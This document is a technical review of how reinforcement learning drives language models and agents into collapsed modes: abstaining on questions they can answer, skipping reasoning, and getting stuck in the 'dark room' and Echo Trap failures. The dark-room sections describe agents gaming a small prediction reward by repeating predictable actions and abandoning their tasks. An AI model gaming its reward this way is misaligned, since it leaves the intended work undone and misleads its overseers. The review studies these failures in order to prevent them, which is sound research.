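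On 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The researchers sampled 256 forced answers per question at several checkpoints. The lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy stayed above the threshold at every checkpoint for 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the seed.

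Paired control runs kept the same random numbers and KL penalty but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering stayed at 100% in all three seeds, so learning to abstain on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. This is strong evidence that the collapse spreads through shared parameters. It is weaker evidence for the role of a bounded readout, because the theorem does not cover ordinary transformers, in which answers and refusals share all their parameters.

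Che and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but only once. It initially answered about half of the questions it could get right, but it too collapsed within ten steps. The median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 100%. The mean ended at 65%, so the model still rarely answered many of the questions. In the paired control, the median rose to 93% by step 10 and then to 100%.

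The late, partial recovery fits the theory of slow average motion, but chance may also have affected its timing. When the model answers with a probability of 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 responses contains an answer about once in ten steps, and the result depends on whether that answer happens to be right. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run with the lowest final median, the model would answer a typical high-accuracy question about once in 2.7 million attempts, so 8,000 steps might never produce the answers needed for recovery.

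Measuring how much escape times vary across more runs of the larger model could help separate the two explanations. If larger batches reduced this variation without making recovery less common, that would favour the explanation based on average motion.

### Confidence reports in place of abstention

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

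αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where α is an extra reward for correctness. After training, the system shows an answer only if c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The slope of the average score with respect to c is 2(q − c). This contains no factor p, so a confidence that is far too low receives a strong correction.

The correctness reward is necessary because confidence scoring alone can give worse answers a higher score. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 removes this incentive to give wrong answers.

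These experiments used α = 2 on the same mixture of questions. In three runs of the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the mean squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run of the larger model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a mean squared error of 0.05. The confidence came from a linear function of the model's internal state, so these results do not show that a model can learn to state a reliable confidence in words.

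### Collapse between reasoning modes

A similar choice arises when a model can either reason at length or answer briefly. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response with a control token for one of these two modes. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use each mode. A correct short answer received a reward of 1, a correct long answer somewhat less, and a wrong answer −1.

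Under ordinary GRPO, the model almost stopped reasoning. Within 120 steps, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses used at each step were long, and the model gave short answers to easy and hard problems alike.

Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way GRPO averages over tokens. GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, so the control token has less weight in a long response. After the initial training, long responses on the MATH-500 benchmark averaged more than 6,000 tokens and short ones about 1,000, so the control token for long reasoning had about a sixth of the weight of the token for short reasoning.

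Unequal weights alone do not explain the direction of the collapse. Suppose long reasoning earns Δ more on average for one prompt, and the model chooses it with probability p. If length is unrelated to correctness within each mode, the average update to its logit is proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ[(1 − p)/T_L + p/T_S],

where T_L and T_S are the lengths of long and short responses. The lengths affect the speed but not the sign. A short answer that earns less than average has a negative advantage, so it also pushes the model towards reasoning.

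Length makes the short mode harder to leave. Near p = 0, the update is proportional to 1/T_L, so moving from short answers to long ones takes about six times as long as moving the other way for the same gain in reward. When prompts share parameters, length can also change the direction of the average update, because prompts with short answers get more weight. These may often be easy prompts that need no reasoning.

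The experiments in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. The models reasoned less often when the weighting by length was closer to GRPO's. When the control token had no extra weight, the mix of long and short responses hardly changed during training. A weak signal on the control token thus slowed learning of which mode to choose, while the weighting of whole responses by length shifted the choice towards short answers.

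Xu and colleagues also point to the bonus for brevity. If seven short correct answers each earn 1 and a long correct answer earns 0.9, the long answer's reward is below the group mean, so GRPO makes that answer less likely. Their method computes advantages from correctness alone and then adds a small bonus for correct short answers.

*Thinkless* remedies this by giving the control token a fixed weight of 1/1,000 in both modes and averaging the remaining tokens separately. For typical MATH-500 responses, this leaves the control token's weight almost unchanged in the short mode and makes it about six times larger in the long mode. With this change, long reasoning became more common at first, then less common as short answers improved. When the weight was 0.5, the model tended to assign problems to long reasoning before it had learned to solve them with short answers.

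The table compares the original reasoning model with the final *Thinkless* model after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The benchmarks contain mathematics problems of varying difficulty.

| Benchmark | Long reasoning used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 |
| MATH-500 | 52% | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 |
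| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 |
| GSM8K | 13% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 |

Part of the drop in accuracy on MATH-500 probably happened before reinforcement learning, since the initial training had already lowered the accuracy of long reasoning to about 83%.

### When skipping reasoning is a good policy

Whether always answering briefly is a degenerate mode depends on the reward. One of the models that Fang and colleagues prepared for reinforcement learning solved 83% of MATH-500 with long reasoning and 72% with short answers. If a correct long answer earned less than about 0.73, always answering briefly would earn more than always reasoning. A policy that chose the right mode for each problem could still earn more than either.

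Skipping reasoning can help a model even when the reward includes no bonus for brevity. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models with GRPO after fine-tuning them on examples in which half of the reasoning passages were empty. During GRPO, the models skipped reasoning more often as their rewards rose, so a decline in reasoning is not by itself evidence of collapse. On geometry problems, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 61% accuracy with 112 tokens per response, compared with 44% and 1,069 tokens for GRPO alone. The supervised stage, which the GRPO-only model lacked, may explain part of the gain.

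### Keeping both modes in the sample

*AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in models that answer questions about documents. Ordinary GRPO soon led the model to skip reasoning on every question. The proposed method rewards the control token for an even split between reasoning and skipping it early in training, and for firm choices later. On a benchmark that requires reasoning about text in images, the trained model reasoned on 62% of questions and got 26.5% right.

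A version rewarded from the start for firm choices about whether to reason never reasoned and got 18.7% right, less than the 21.6% before reinforcement learning. It probably settled at that extreme because the model reasoned on only about 10% of the questions before this training, and a reward for firmness creates a basin on each side of an even split. The successful version also rewarded whichever mode was more accurate, so its gain does not come from entropy alone.

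A more direct approach is to force the model to use both modes. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) balances long and short responses during training. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forces half of the responses to each prompt into each mode and trains only the token that selects the mode. Its update does not reduce the weight of forced responses that the policy would seldom choose, so it avoids the factor p that makes a rare mode slow to return. It also compares each response only with others in the same mode across the batch, so the average advantage within each mode is zero. This limits how far the whole batch can push a shared bias towards one mode.

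*AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose whether to reason before answering. When the training data favour one mode, it leaves the token for that choice out of the loss. This removes the direct pressure to collapse into that mode, but it also prevents the model from learning a better choice from the reward on that token. Updates to the rest of the response can still change the choice because they change the same parameters.

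The collapse in *Thinkless* shows how a policy enters a low-effort mode, so it can't tell us how long escape takes. Measuring the collapsed model's average update, as described at the start, could help show whether the model is on a plateau or in a trap. If that update favoured reasoning where it helps, the model might recover slowly with further training, without needing lucky samples. An update away from reasoning would be inconclusive, because in the abstention model the average update first suppresses answers and later restores them.

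## Experiments on language-model agents that stop completing tasks

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, reading an observation and choosing an action at each one. Long tasks often end in failure, which leaves little reward to learn from, so engineers sometimes add a small reward at every step. In experiments published in 2026, one such reward led agents to stop completing tasks altogether, and several attempts to reverse the collapse failed.

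### A small reward for correct predictions

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents used Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each attempt lasted up to 50 steps and earned a reward of 10 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. Each invalid action reduced the reward by 0.1.

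At every step the agent also predicted its next observation: where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and the state of a container. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward for step t was

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.

Over a whole attempt the intermediate scores cancel, so the total is λ times the difference between the last score and the first. This total can never exceed 0.1, which looks harmless beside a reward of 10. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise don't just stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

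### How normalization enlarges the reward

Wang applied GRPO's usual normalization to individual steps, pooled across all the attempts in a group. For example, four attempts of 50 steps each make a pool of 200 steps.

If one attempt succeeds, the reward of 10 makes the standard deviation so large that a prediction reward of 0.1 changes an advantage by at most about 0.14. If every attempt fails, the only reward differences in the pool come from the prediction rewards and the penalties for invalid actions, and without these every advantage would be zero.

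Suppose in such a pool the score rises from 0 to 1 on two steps, falls back to 0 on two others and otherwise stays the same. The mean reward is zero and the standard deviation is 0.1 × √(4/200), or 0.014. Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +7.1 for each rise and −7.1 for each fall. With λ = 0.01, the rewards and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

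Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 when the algorithm did not divide. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, with peak advantages of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2.

The cancellation over a whole attempt gives no protection, because GRPO scores each step separately. By the time the agent makes a prediction, the previous score is fixed, so the agent can raise the step's reward only by predicting well. A good prediction reduces what the next step can earn, but GRPO counts that reduction only against the next step. The agent can also make prediction easier by choosing actions whose results it already knows.

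This creates a feedback loop. As the agent turns to familiar places and repeated actions, it completes fewer tasks, and more groups consist entirely of failures. In a run with groups of eight, the share of such groups rose from 50–60% to 100%, and the success rate fell to zero at about the same time. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25%.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B agent for 12 attempts and compared it with a healthy agent of the same size. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It almost never took an invalid action.

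### Collapse at three sizes and three group sizes

All three models collapsed. The table shows success on 140 test games after 150 training steps, except for the early peak, which comes from evaluations of 32 games during training.

| Model | Early peak | First evaluation at 0% | Final success | Final success without the prediction reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | 18.8% (step 15) | step 30 | 0% | 17.9% |
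| 4B | 34.4% (step 25) | step 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% (step 20) | step 65 | 0% | 45.0% |

Wang had predicted that smaller models would collapse sooner. When the 8B model collapsed before the 4B one, Wang proposed that the timing depends on how fast a model learns to predict relative to how fast it learns the task. However, the data give little support for any ordering of the two larger models, because a second 4B run with a different seed first reached zero at about step 55, before the 8B run did.

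Wang also compared group sizes, keeping the number of attempts per step at 32 and dividing them into eight groups of four, four groups of eight or two groups of 16. Success was zero from step 85 onward with groups of four, from step 135 with groups of eight and from step 80 with groups of 16. Larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of failures, but they did not prevent collapse. One run per size is not enough to tell whether they delay it, because even two runs with groups of four collapsed 30 steps apart.

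Agents also collapsed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With 1,000 products, the success rate never rose above 9.4%. With 1.18 million products, it was similar to that of ordinary training for about 60 steps, then declined and stayed at zero from about step 105.

### Preventing the collapse and trying to reverse it

Wang changed the training of the 4B agent in several ways, some from the start and some after the decline had begun. The table gives the average success over the last six evaluations of each run.

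| Training of the 4B agent | Final success |
|---|---:|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward throughout | 1.0% |
| Subtract the group mean but do not divide | 51.6% |
| Drop groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Withdraw the prediction reward during the early gains | 40.1% |
| Withdraw the prediction reward slowly, over the whole run | 0% |
| Stop dividing after collapse | 0% |

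The most informative test is removing the division while keeping the prediction reward, because this single change prevents the collapse. An agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward added nothing useful.

Dropping the all-failure groups removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, which may explain why this agent finished ten points below the baseline. But the three baseline seeds ended at 39.1%, 49.5% and 51.6%, so a single run at about 40% could be a partial rescue or a complete one with an unlucky seed. The result of withdrawing the reward early is ambiguous for the same reason.

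Three algorithms that do not divide by a group's standard deviation, including PPO, did not collapse with the same prediction reward, but a variant of GRPO that groups steps differently and keeps the division did. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar variance, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but never became stuck at zero. Amplified noise slows learning, but the collapse also seems to require a reward that the agent can earn without doing the task.

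Wang tried three ways of reversing a collapse. One was to train the 1.7B agent for another 120 steps with the same setup, but it did not recover. Another was to reduce the prediction reward gradually to zero in a 4B run. That agent began to decline around step 57, when the reward's weight λ was still 0.068, and did not recover in the last 30 steps, when λ was below 0.01. Wang describes those steps as effectively ordinary GRPO, but normalization can give a reward with λ = 0.01 as much influence as one with λ = 0.1. Gradually reducing the reward is therefore a weaker test than it appears, at least until the predictions become so uniform that they no longer create differences in reward.

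The third test avoids this problem. Wang took the second 4B run at step 125, about 70 steps after it first reached zero, and trained it for 50 more steps without the division. The largest advantages fell to about 0.1, as intended, but the model scored 0% in all 11 evaluations.

After collapse, the agents' text became more varied again, but their success at tasks did not recover. Entropy rose to 0.39 in the 1.7B agent, 0.44 in the 4B agent and 0.52 in the 8B agent. Wang suggests that the KL penalty pulled the agents' wording back towards that of the starting models.

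### Is the collapsed state absorbing?

The tests show only that the agents did not escape the collapsed state within the steps allowed. Wang calls this state absorbing, which is a stronger claim. A softmax policy still gives every sequence of actions some probability, so a lucky success remains possible.

If a collapsed agent succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no successes in 50 training steps with 32 attempts each. The evaluations could not detect such a low rate either. They also used a sampling temperature of 0.4, which makes rare actions even rarer. With two options, a choice that has a 1% probability at temperature 1 has a probability of about 0.001% at temperature 0.4.

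The state may also change as the collapse proceeds. While predictions still vary, it resembles a trap, because the update in all-failure groups favours predictable behaviour and a declining agent has to overcome that push. Once every attempt fails and every prediction is right, neither reward creates differences between attempts, and only the KL penalty and an occasional invalid action still move the policy. With the division removed, a single success would have had an advantage dozens of times larger than the remaining differences, so the agent may have lacked only a success to learn from.

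None of the rescue attempts supplied one. Starting the agent partway through a solved task, as Qu and colleagues did with mathematics problems, would make success more likely. If the agent then relearned the task and kept completing it from the normal start, the collapsed state would be a practical barrier to ordinary training rather than an absorbing state of the policy.

### One recipe, three histories

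Wang also trained agents with the prediction signal as a separate supervised loss instead of as part of the reward. The agent learned from the correct description of the next observation, alongside GRPO on the task reward. This auxiliary loss does not go through the group normalization. All ten 4B runs with such a loss stayed healthy, but three 8B runs that differed only in their seeds developed very differently.

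- With seed 0, success reached 34.4%, then fell to zero by about step 20 and stayed there for the remaining 130 steps. The agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36.
- With seed 42, three evaluations between steps 20 and 30 gave 0%. The agent then recovered, averaged 72.4% over the last six evaluations and completed 85.0% of the 140 test games.
- With seed 96, success reached 71.9% by step 40, then fell to zero at about step 85.

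The second run is the only one in these experiments recorded as escaping zero success. Zero successes in three evaluations of 32 games each are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so the agent may still have been completing a few tasks. At a 1% success rate, there is an 80% chance of at least one success in the 160 training attempts between two evaluations. It is unclear whether this agent was ever in the same state as the one with seed 0.

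The third run had the best results of all the runs at step 40 but later collapsed, so high success is not necessarily a safe end point. Training stopped at step 150. With more training, the successful run might also have collapsed, and the stuck runs might have escaped.

Halving the weight of the auxiliary loss on seed 0 gave a final success rate of 65.1%. Wang concludes that the weight helps cause the collapse. That is plausible, but even with the same seed, the runs diverge after the first update, because a different weight changes the model and therefore the attempts it produces. If a third of full-weight runs stay healthy, a single half-weight run would have a one-in-three chance of staying healthy even if the weight made no difference.

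An 8B run that learned from descriptions belonging to other steps also avoided collapse and completed 79.3% of the test games. Wang calculates an 11% chance that this run and the half-weight run would both avoid collapse if the true collapse rate were two in three. This treats the rate as known, although it comes from only three runs. If the two collapses were distributed at random among the five runs, there would be a 30% chance that both fell among the three full-weight runs on correct descriptions. Those three seeds show that the recipe can produce both outcomes, but they barely constrain its collapse rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%.

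At 4B, auxiliary training on shuffled descriptions or random words raised success at least as much as training on correct descriptions. The benefit therefore seems to come from the additional supervised updates rather than from anything the agent learned about its surroundings by prediction.

### The Echo Trap

Agents can also collapse without a reward for prediction. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on three small tasks: choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and crossing a slippery frozen lake. On the first two, success rose and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. The agent's reasoning was varied at first but turned into a few fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues named this pattern the Echo Trap.

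The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often changed before the average reward did. In a frozen-lake run with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. But at step 40 the agent was performing almost perfectly. A small spread, like a high share of silent groups, is therefore a warning only when success is low.

The size of the gradient spiked later, at step 170 on the slot machines, 110 in Sokoban and 90 on the frozen lake. Wang and colleagues describe the collapse after such a spike as irreversible. They base this on the training curves, which are weaker evidence than a deliberate attempt to rescue a collapsed run would provide.

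Their main remedy was to train only on the tasks with the largest spread in reward. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse for the whole run. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit also helped.

Reasoning became shorter during training even with these remedies. In Sokoban, its average length fell from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps. Agents trained without written reasoning did about as well on that task, so the shortening may have been an efficient response to the reward.

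*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, explains why entropy can miss this kind of failure. It divides the variety in an agent's reasoning into variety among responses to the same input and differences between responses to different inputs. Entropy measures only the first, so it can stay high when an agent phrases its reasoning in many ways but ignores the problem it was given. The paper calls this condition template collapse.

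The researchers test whether reasoning depends on the input by computing how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. If it is no more likely under its own prompt than under the others, it does not depend on the input. Across training runs, a measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

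Their explanation again involves tasks on which every attempt earns a similar reward. The reward gradient on such tasks is weak, but the gradients from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stay about the same size, so these generic terms dominate the update. Their gradients would also shrink near a deterministic policy, but they need not in template collapse, because the wording remains varied.

In a direct test, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into quarters by the spread of their rewards and trained a separate agent on each quarter. Success declined steadily from the quarter with the largest spread to the one with the smallest. Filtering out tasks with little spread raised the best success rate in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% for a three-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

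They also varied the group size in Sokoban while keeping the total at 128 attempts. Without filtering, groups of 2, 4 and 16 gave success rates of 18.8%, 24.2% and 15.6%. With filtering, the rates were 27.3%, 27.4% and 23.6%. Filtering for informative tasks made more difference than changing the group size.

### Likelihood displacement in search agents

A search agent answers questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with three or seven billion parameters to do this. All four collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO.

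They propose likelihood displacement as the cause, in which a model becomes less likely to produce correct responses even though training rewards them. Correct and incorrect responses often begin with the same search. In one example, two responses about a 2015 rugby league final retrieved the same information, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the scoring rule marked wrong. GRPO then penalized every token of the second response, including those in its successful search.

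The advantages in a group always add up to zero. With one correct response out of five, the correct one gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five begin with the same search, the updates to that search's probability cancel out, and the probability stalls. It can fall if the wrong responses contain less likely tokens, because these produce larger gradients. Since the responses have similar internal representations, lowering the probability of the wrong ones also lowers the probability of the correct ones.

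Deng and colleagues observed three phases in one run. At first, the probability of correct responses barely changed while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability fell quickly, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct one, and the model had also begun to write long stretches of nonsense.

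To separate the effect of GRPO from other changes, they applied a single update using one question at a time and measured the probability of the correct responses before and after. Between steps 120 and 140, this probability fell for more than half of the questions tested. This is good evidence that the updates cause the decline, though the questions came from a sample of only 50.

The remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the probability of an action from a response with a non-negative advantage. In a three-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it remained stable through the 500 steps shown. For one of the larger models, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. The 35.0% comes from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain may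 reflect the longer training that stability allowed.

Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with three billion parameters fell into a low-effort mode in which it answered from memory and did not learn to search. Its average accuracy was 21.2%. With the penalty, it learned to search once per question and reached 37.4%. A version with a weaker penalty on changes to the final answer encouraged further searches and raised accuracy to 42.7%. Both penalized runs used the penalty from the start, so they test whether it prevents the low-effort mode, not whether it helps a model escape it.

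### Traps and runaway updates

Small numerical errors may also start a collapse. Training systems usually generate responses with fast software and compute updates with different software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) attributes many collapses to a vicious cycle that begins with this mismatch. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch depends on the weights the model has reached during training, and smaller updates suppress it.

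Deng and colleagues object that this account does not explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on search tasks. The two causes could still reinforce each other, because both involve low-probability responses. However, numerical mismatch is a poor explanation for the dark-room collapse, because the healthy and collapsed agents used the same numerical precision and the same kind of generation software, and removing one division changed the outcome.

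The warning signs also differ. Wang devised an alarm that goes off when entropy has fallen, predictions are at least 95% accurate and attempts last almost the full 50 steps. It detected three later collapses 73, 53 and 13 training steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. It would have missed the collapses in search agents, because entropy rises sharply before them. It also does not apply to the 8B runs with the auxiliary loss, because their attempts did not lengthen in the same way.

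In the search agents, each update makes correct responses less likely and the next update more damaging, until the text no longer makes sense. A weak penalty delayed this by only about 20 steps, which suggests a runaway instability. Escape-rate theory does not apply to such a process, because the policy is not resting in a basin and never settles back into its earlier state.

The Echo Trap is harder to classify. Its fixed phrases suggest that the policy has settled into a narrow mode, but its gradient spikes suggest instability. Training several copies of a collapsed agent from the same checkpoint could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent were stuck in a narrow mode, most copies would keep their fixed phrases and a few might escape at widely different times. If the updates were diverging, the copies would keep changing and their gradients would stay large.

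## Counting outcomes across random seeds

Runs of the same training recipe with different seeds sometimes end in two clusters, one near the top of the scoring scale and one near the bottom. A count of final scores does not give an escape rate on its own. The simplest explanation for the clusters is that some runs escaped from a degenerate mode and the rest did not, but the same clusters can form in other ways.

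### Three causes of two clusters

Earlier sections described two reasons why outcomes can split into distinct groups across seeds: runs escape the same trap at random times, or early differences send them into separate basins. A split can also occur without a trap. If every run is crossing a plateau and learning times vary widely, training can end when only some runs have finished learning. Few runs will be partway between the two groups if performance rises quickly at the end of the plateau.

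Suppose half the runs reach the better mode within 7,000 steps. The table shows what to expect under each cause if training continues to 14,000 steps, and if an experimenter copies one stuck run at step 7,000 and trains each copy for another 7,000 steps with fresh random samples. For the plateau, about two-thirds of learning times lie within a factor of 1.5 of 7,000 steps.

| Cause of the clusters | Share in the better mode at step 14,000 | Copies of one stuck run |
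|---|---:|---|
| One trap with a constant escape rate | 75% | About half escape, at scattered times |
| Different basins from the start | 50% | Almost none escape |
| A plateau cut short | 96% | Usually all escape, at similar times |

The simplest test of a constant escape rate is to continue the stuck runs. If five runs are stuck at step 7,000 and none escapes by step 14,000, a constant rate is an unlikely explanation. A constant rate that gives each run a 50% chance of escaping in that interval would leave all five stuck only 3% of the time, and would free all five equally rarely.

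Restarting copies of a run with new random seeds can also show when the outcome stops depending on which samples the run draws. The copies should keep the optimizer's stored averages as well as the weights, so that only the samples differ. If copies made at step 10 split between the two modes but copies made at step 500 all end in the same mode as the original run, the outcome was settled between those steps. Copying several stuck runs tests whether they are equally likely to escape. If half the copies of one run escape and no copies of another do, a single escape rate cannot describe both runs.

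On a plateau where good answers are very rare, the copies may also improve at scattered times. Training with much larger batches, which average away the noise, would then help distinguish a plateau from a trap.

The standard deviation of the waiting times equals their mean if the escape rate is constant, but is only about 0.4 times the mean for the plateau in the table. The measured ratio of standard deviation to mean has a standard error of roughly 1/√n after n escapes, or 0.22 after 20, which is enough to distinguish the two cases.

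Leaving out runs that never escape makes the estimated mean wait too short. If the true mean is 10,000 steps and training stops at 7,000, the runs that escape have waited only about 3,100 steps on average. Dividing the total steps all runs spent in the bad mode by the number of escapes corrects this bias if the escape rate is constant.

Runs can fall out of a good mode as well as escape a bad one, as two of the three 8B household-task agents did. Researchers therefore need to know when each kind of change happens, not just the final scores.

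### Equation solving: a gap with a stalled group below it

In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) used PPO to train an agent that solves equations one algebraic step at a time, rewarding it for making an equation simpler. Most of the 10,000 training equations came from four families that require a substitution, such as quadratics, and the rest did not require one. Across all the training variants, no run had a test accuracy between 0.10 and 0.27. Three of the five runs with the basic recipe finished above this gap.

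The stalled runs had learned something, but during training at least 85% of the equations they solved came from the easiest class, and they solved almost none that needed a substitution. In successful runs, most solves were split about evenly among the four substitution families. The stalled networks still represented these families as separate groups internally, so O'Keeffe suspects that the problem lay in how they chose actions. This makes it plausible that the runs were stuck in a poor basin, but the final scores cannot show whether more training would have freed them.

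O'Keeffe also tried a curriculum that gave more practice on classes where the agent was improving or that it had rarely seen. Six of eight runs escaped, compared with three of five for the basic recipe. Chance alone would almost always produce a difference at least this large (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 1.0). O'Keeffe gave the curriculum extra runs because its first three had all escaped, which weakens the comparison further. If the eight runs include those three, then three of the other five escaped, the same as with the basic recipe.

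The result also depends on what counts as an escape. O'Keeffe set the threshold at 0.2. The three successful runs of the basic recipe scored 0.27, 0.83 and, judging from their average of 0.47, about 0.31. All six successful curriculum runs scored at least 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, one of the five basic runs would count as an escape, against six of the eight curriculum runs (p = 0.10). The curriculum may do more to help runs master further families after they leave the poor mode than to help them leave it.

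O'Keeffe's parallel training was not deterministic, so repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce its result exactly. In six such repeats on a smaller benchmark, accuracy changed by 0.08 on average and by 0.25 at most. A seed therefore labels a run but may not control all of its randomness.

### Cumulative damage: an early choice, with exceptions

The main problem in *Completion vs Optimality* is a simulated 49-year career in bricklaying. Working harder earns more reward now but damages the worker's knee, which reduces later rewards. In one set of experiments, the division of time between activities was fixed, and the learner chose only how hard to work. Eight of ten runs reached nearly the same policy, which started at maximum effort and then steadily reduced it. They ended with a knee-health score of 0.52, compared with 0.79 under the best plan that dynamic programming found.

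All eight reached maximum initial effort within the first 10,000 training steps, about 1% of the total. This suggests that runs settle into a basin early rather than stay in one trap for a long time before escaping. A test with shorter careers also supports this. Six to eight of ten runs adopted the poor policy at every career length, even though the longest runs had almost four times as many training steps as the shortest. If runs escaped at a steady rate, fewer of the longer runs should end with the poor policy, although a low escape rate could easily go undetected with ten runs per setting.

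One of the two exceptions is harder to explain by an early choice, because the run moved to a low-effort policy close to the best plan only after its reward collapsed in the middle of training.

The researchers then started every run with an effort of about 0.2, close to the best plan. Four of ten runs avoided the poor policy, compared with two of ten before, but chance would often produce a difference this large (p = 0.63). The other six moved to maximum effort within the first 10,000 updates, so starting near the good policy was evidently not enough to keep a run there.

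Even the count of four is generous, because it is based on the shape of each run's effort over time, and one of the four runs ended with a health score of 0.54, barely above the poor cluster. Both seeds that had originally escaped did so again. If the seed made no difference, both would be among the four escapes 13% of the time, so this is only a hint that something fixed by the seed influences the outcome.

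In a second environment, a simulated 20-season basketball career, the ten runs formed three clusters. Four reached the poor policy, three reached an intermediate one and three came close to the best plan. Several basins of attraction would explain this more naturally than a single trap with one exit.

### Interface agents: two clusters from a mixture of methods

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to operate websites. In their least stable case, which involved clicking a filter for remote jobs, the scores of ten training runs clustered near 0.09 and 0.80. The score was the share of selected screens on which the model made the right click, not the share of tasks it completed.

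The training objective combined reinforcement learning, through a GRPO term, with direct imitation of the correct action, which a separate model supplied. On a different task, where the agent had to learn to stop, Sahu and Pandey trained with each part alone. The model never learned to stop on the test screens with the GRPO term, but learned to stop on all of them with imitation. The clusters in the clicking task may therefore be better evidence about unreliable imitation than about escape through reward.

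The evidence for two clusters is also borderline. Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of scores departs from a single-peaked distribution. It gave p = 0.07 with ten runs, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and p = 0.38 with five. A comparison of fitted curves favoured two peaks more clearly.

To find where the variation came from, Sahu and Pandey collected three independent sets of training data and trained eight seeds on each. On the clicking task, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither explained. In one case, training the same configuration twice gave scores of 0.05 and 0.86.

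Three of the ten original runs scored below 0.10, but none of 24 runs did when their training sets were subsamples of a single batch of data. Varying only the seed, or reusing one batch, can therefore hide failures that would appear in a full repetition of the experiment.

### When the starting model decides

Runs may also agree almost completely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, pretrained small transformers on artificial sequences and then trained them to choose a token from the right class. There were three classes of two tokens each, and both tokens in a class earned the same reward.

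Three pretrained models were each trained with eight new seeds under GRPO and eight under the exact gradient, without a KL penalty. All 48 runs collapsed. Within each of three classes, the policy came to prefer one token regardless of the preceding sequence. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model, class and training method, all eight seeds settled on the same token. If each run had chosen its token at random, all eight would have agreed less than 1% of the time.

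Training with the exact gradient removes the noise from sampling answers, but the choice of training sequences is still random. In each class of each model, it favoured the same token as most or all of the GRPO runs. The collapse therefore did not require sampled answers, and sampling them seldom affected which token the policy came to favour.

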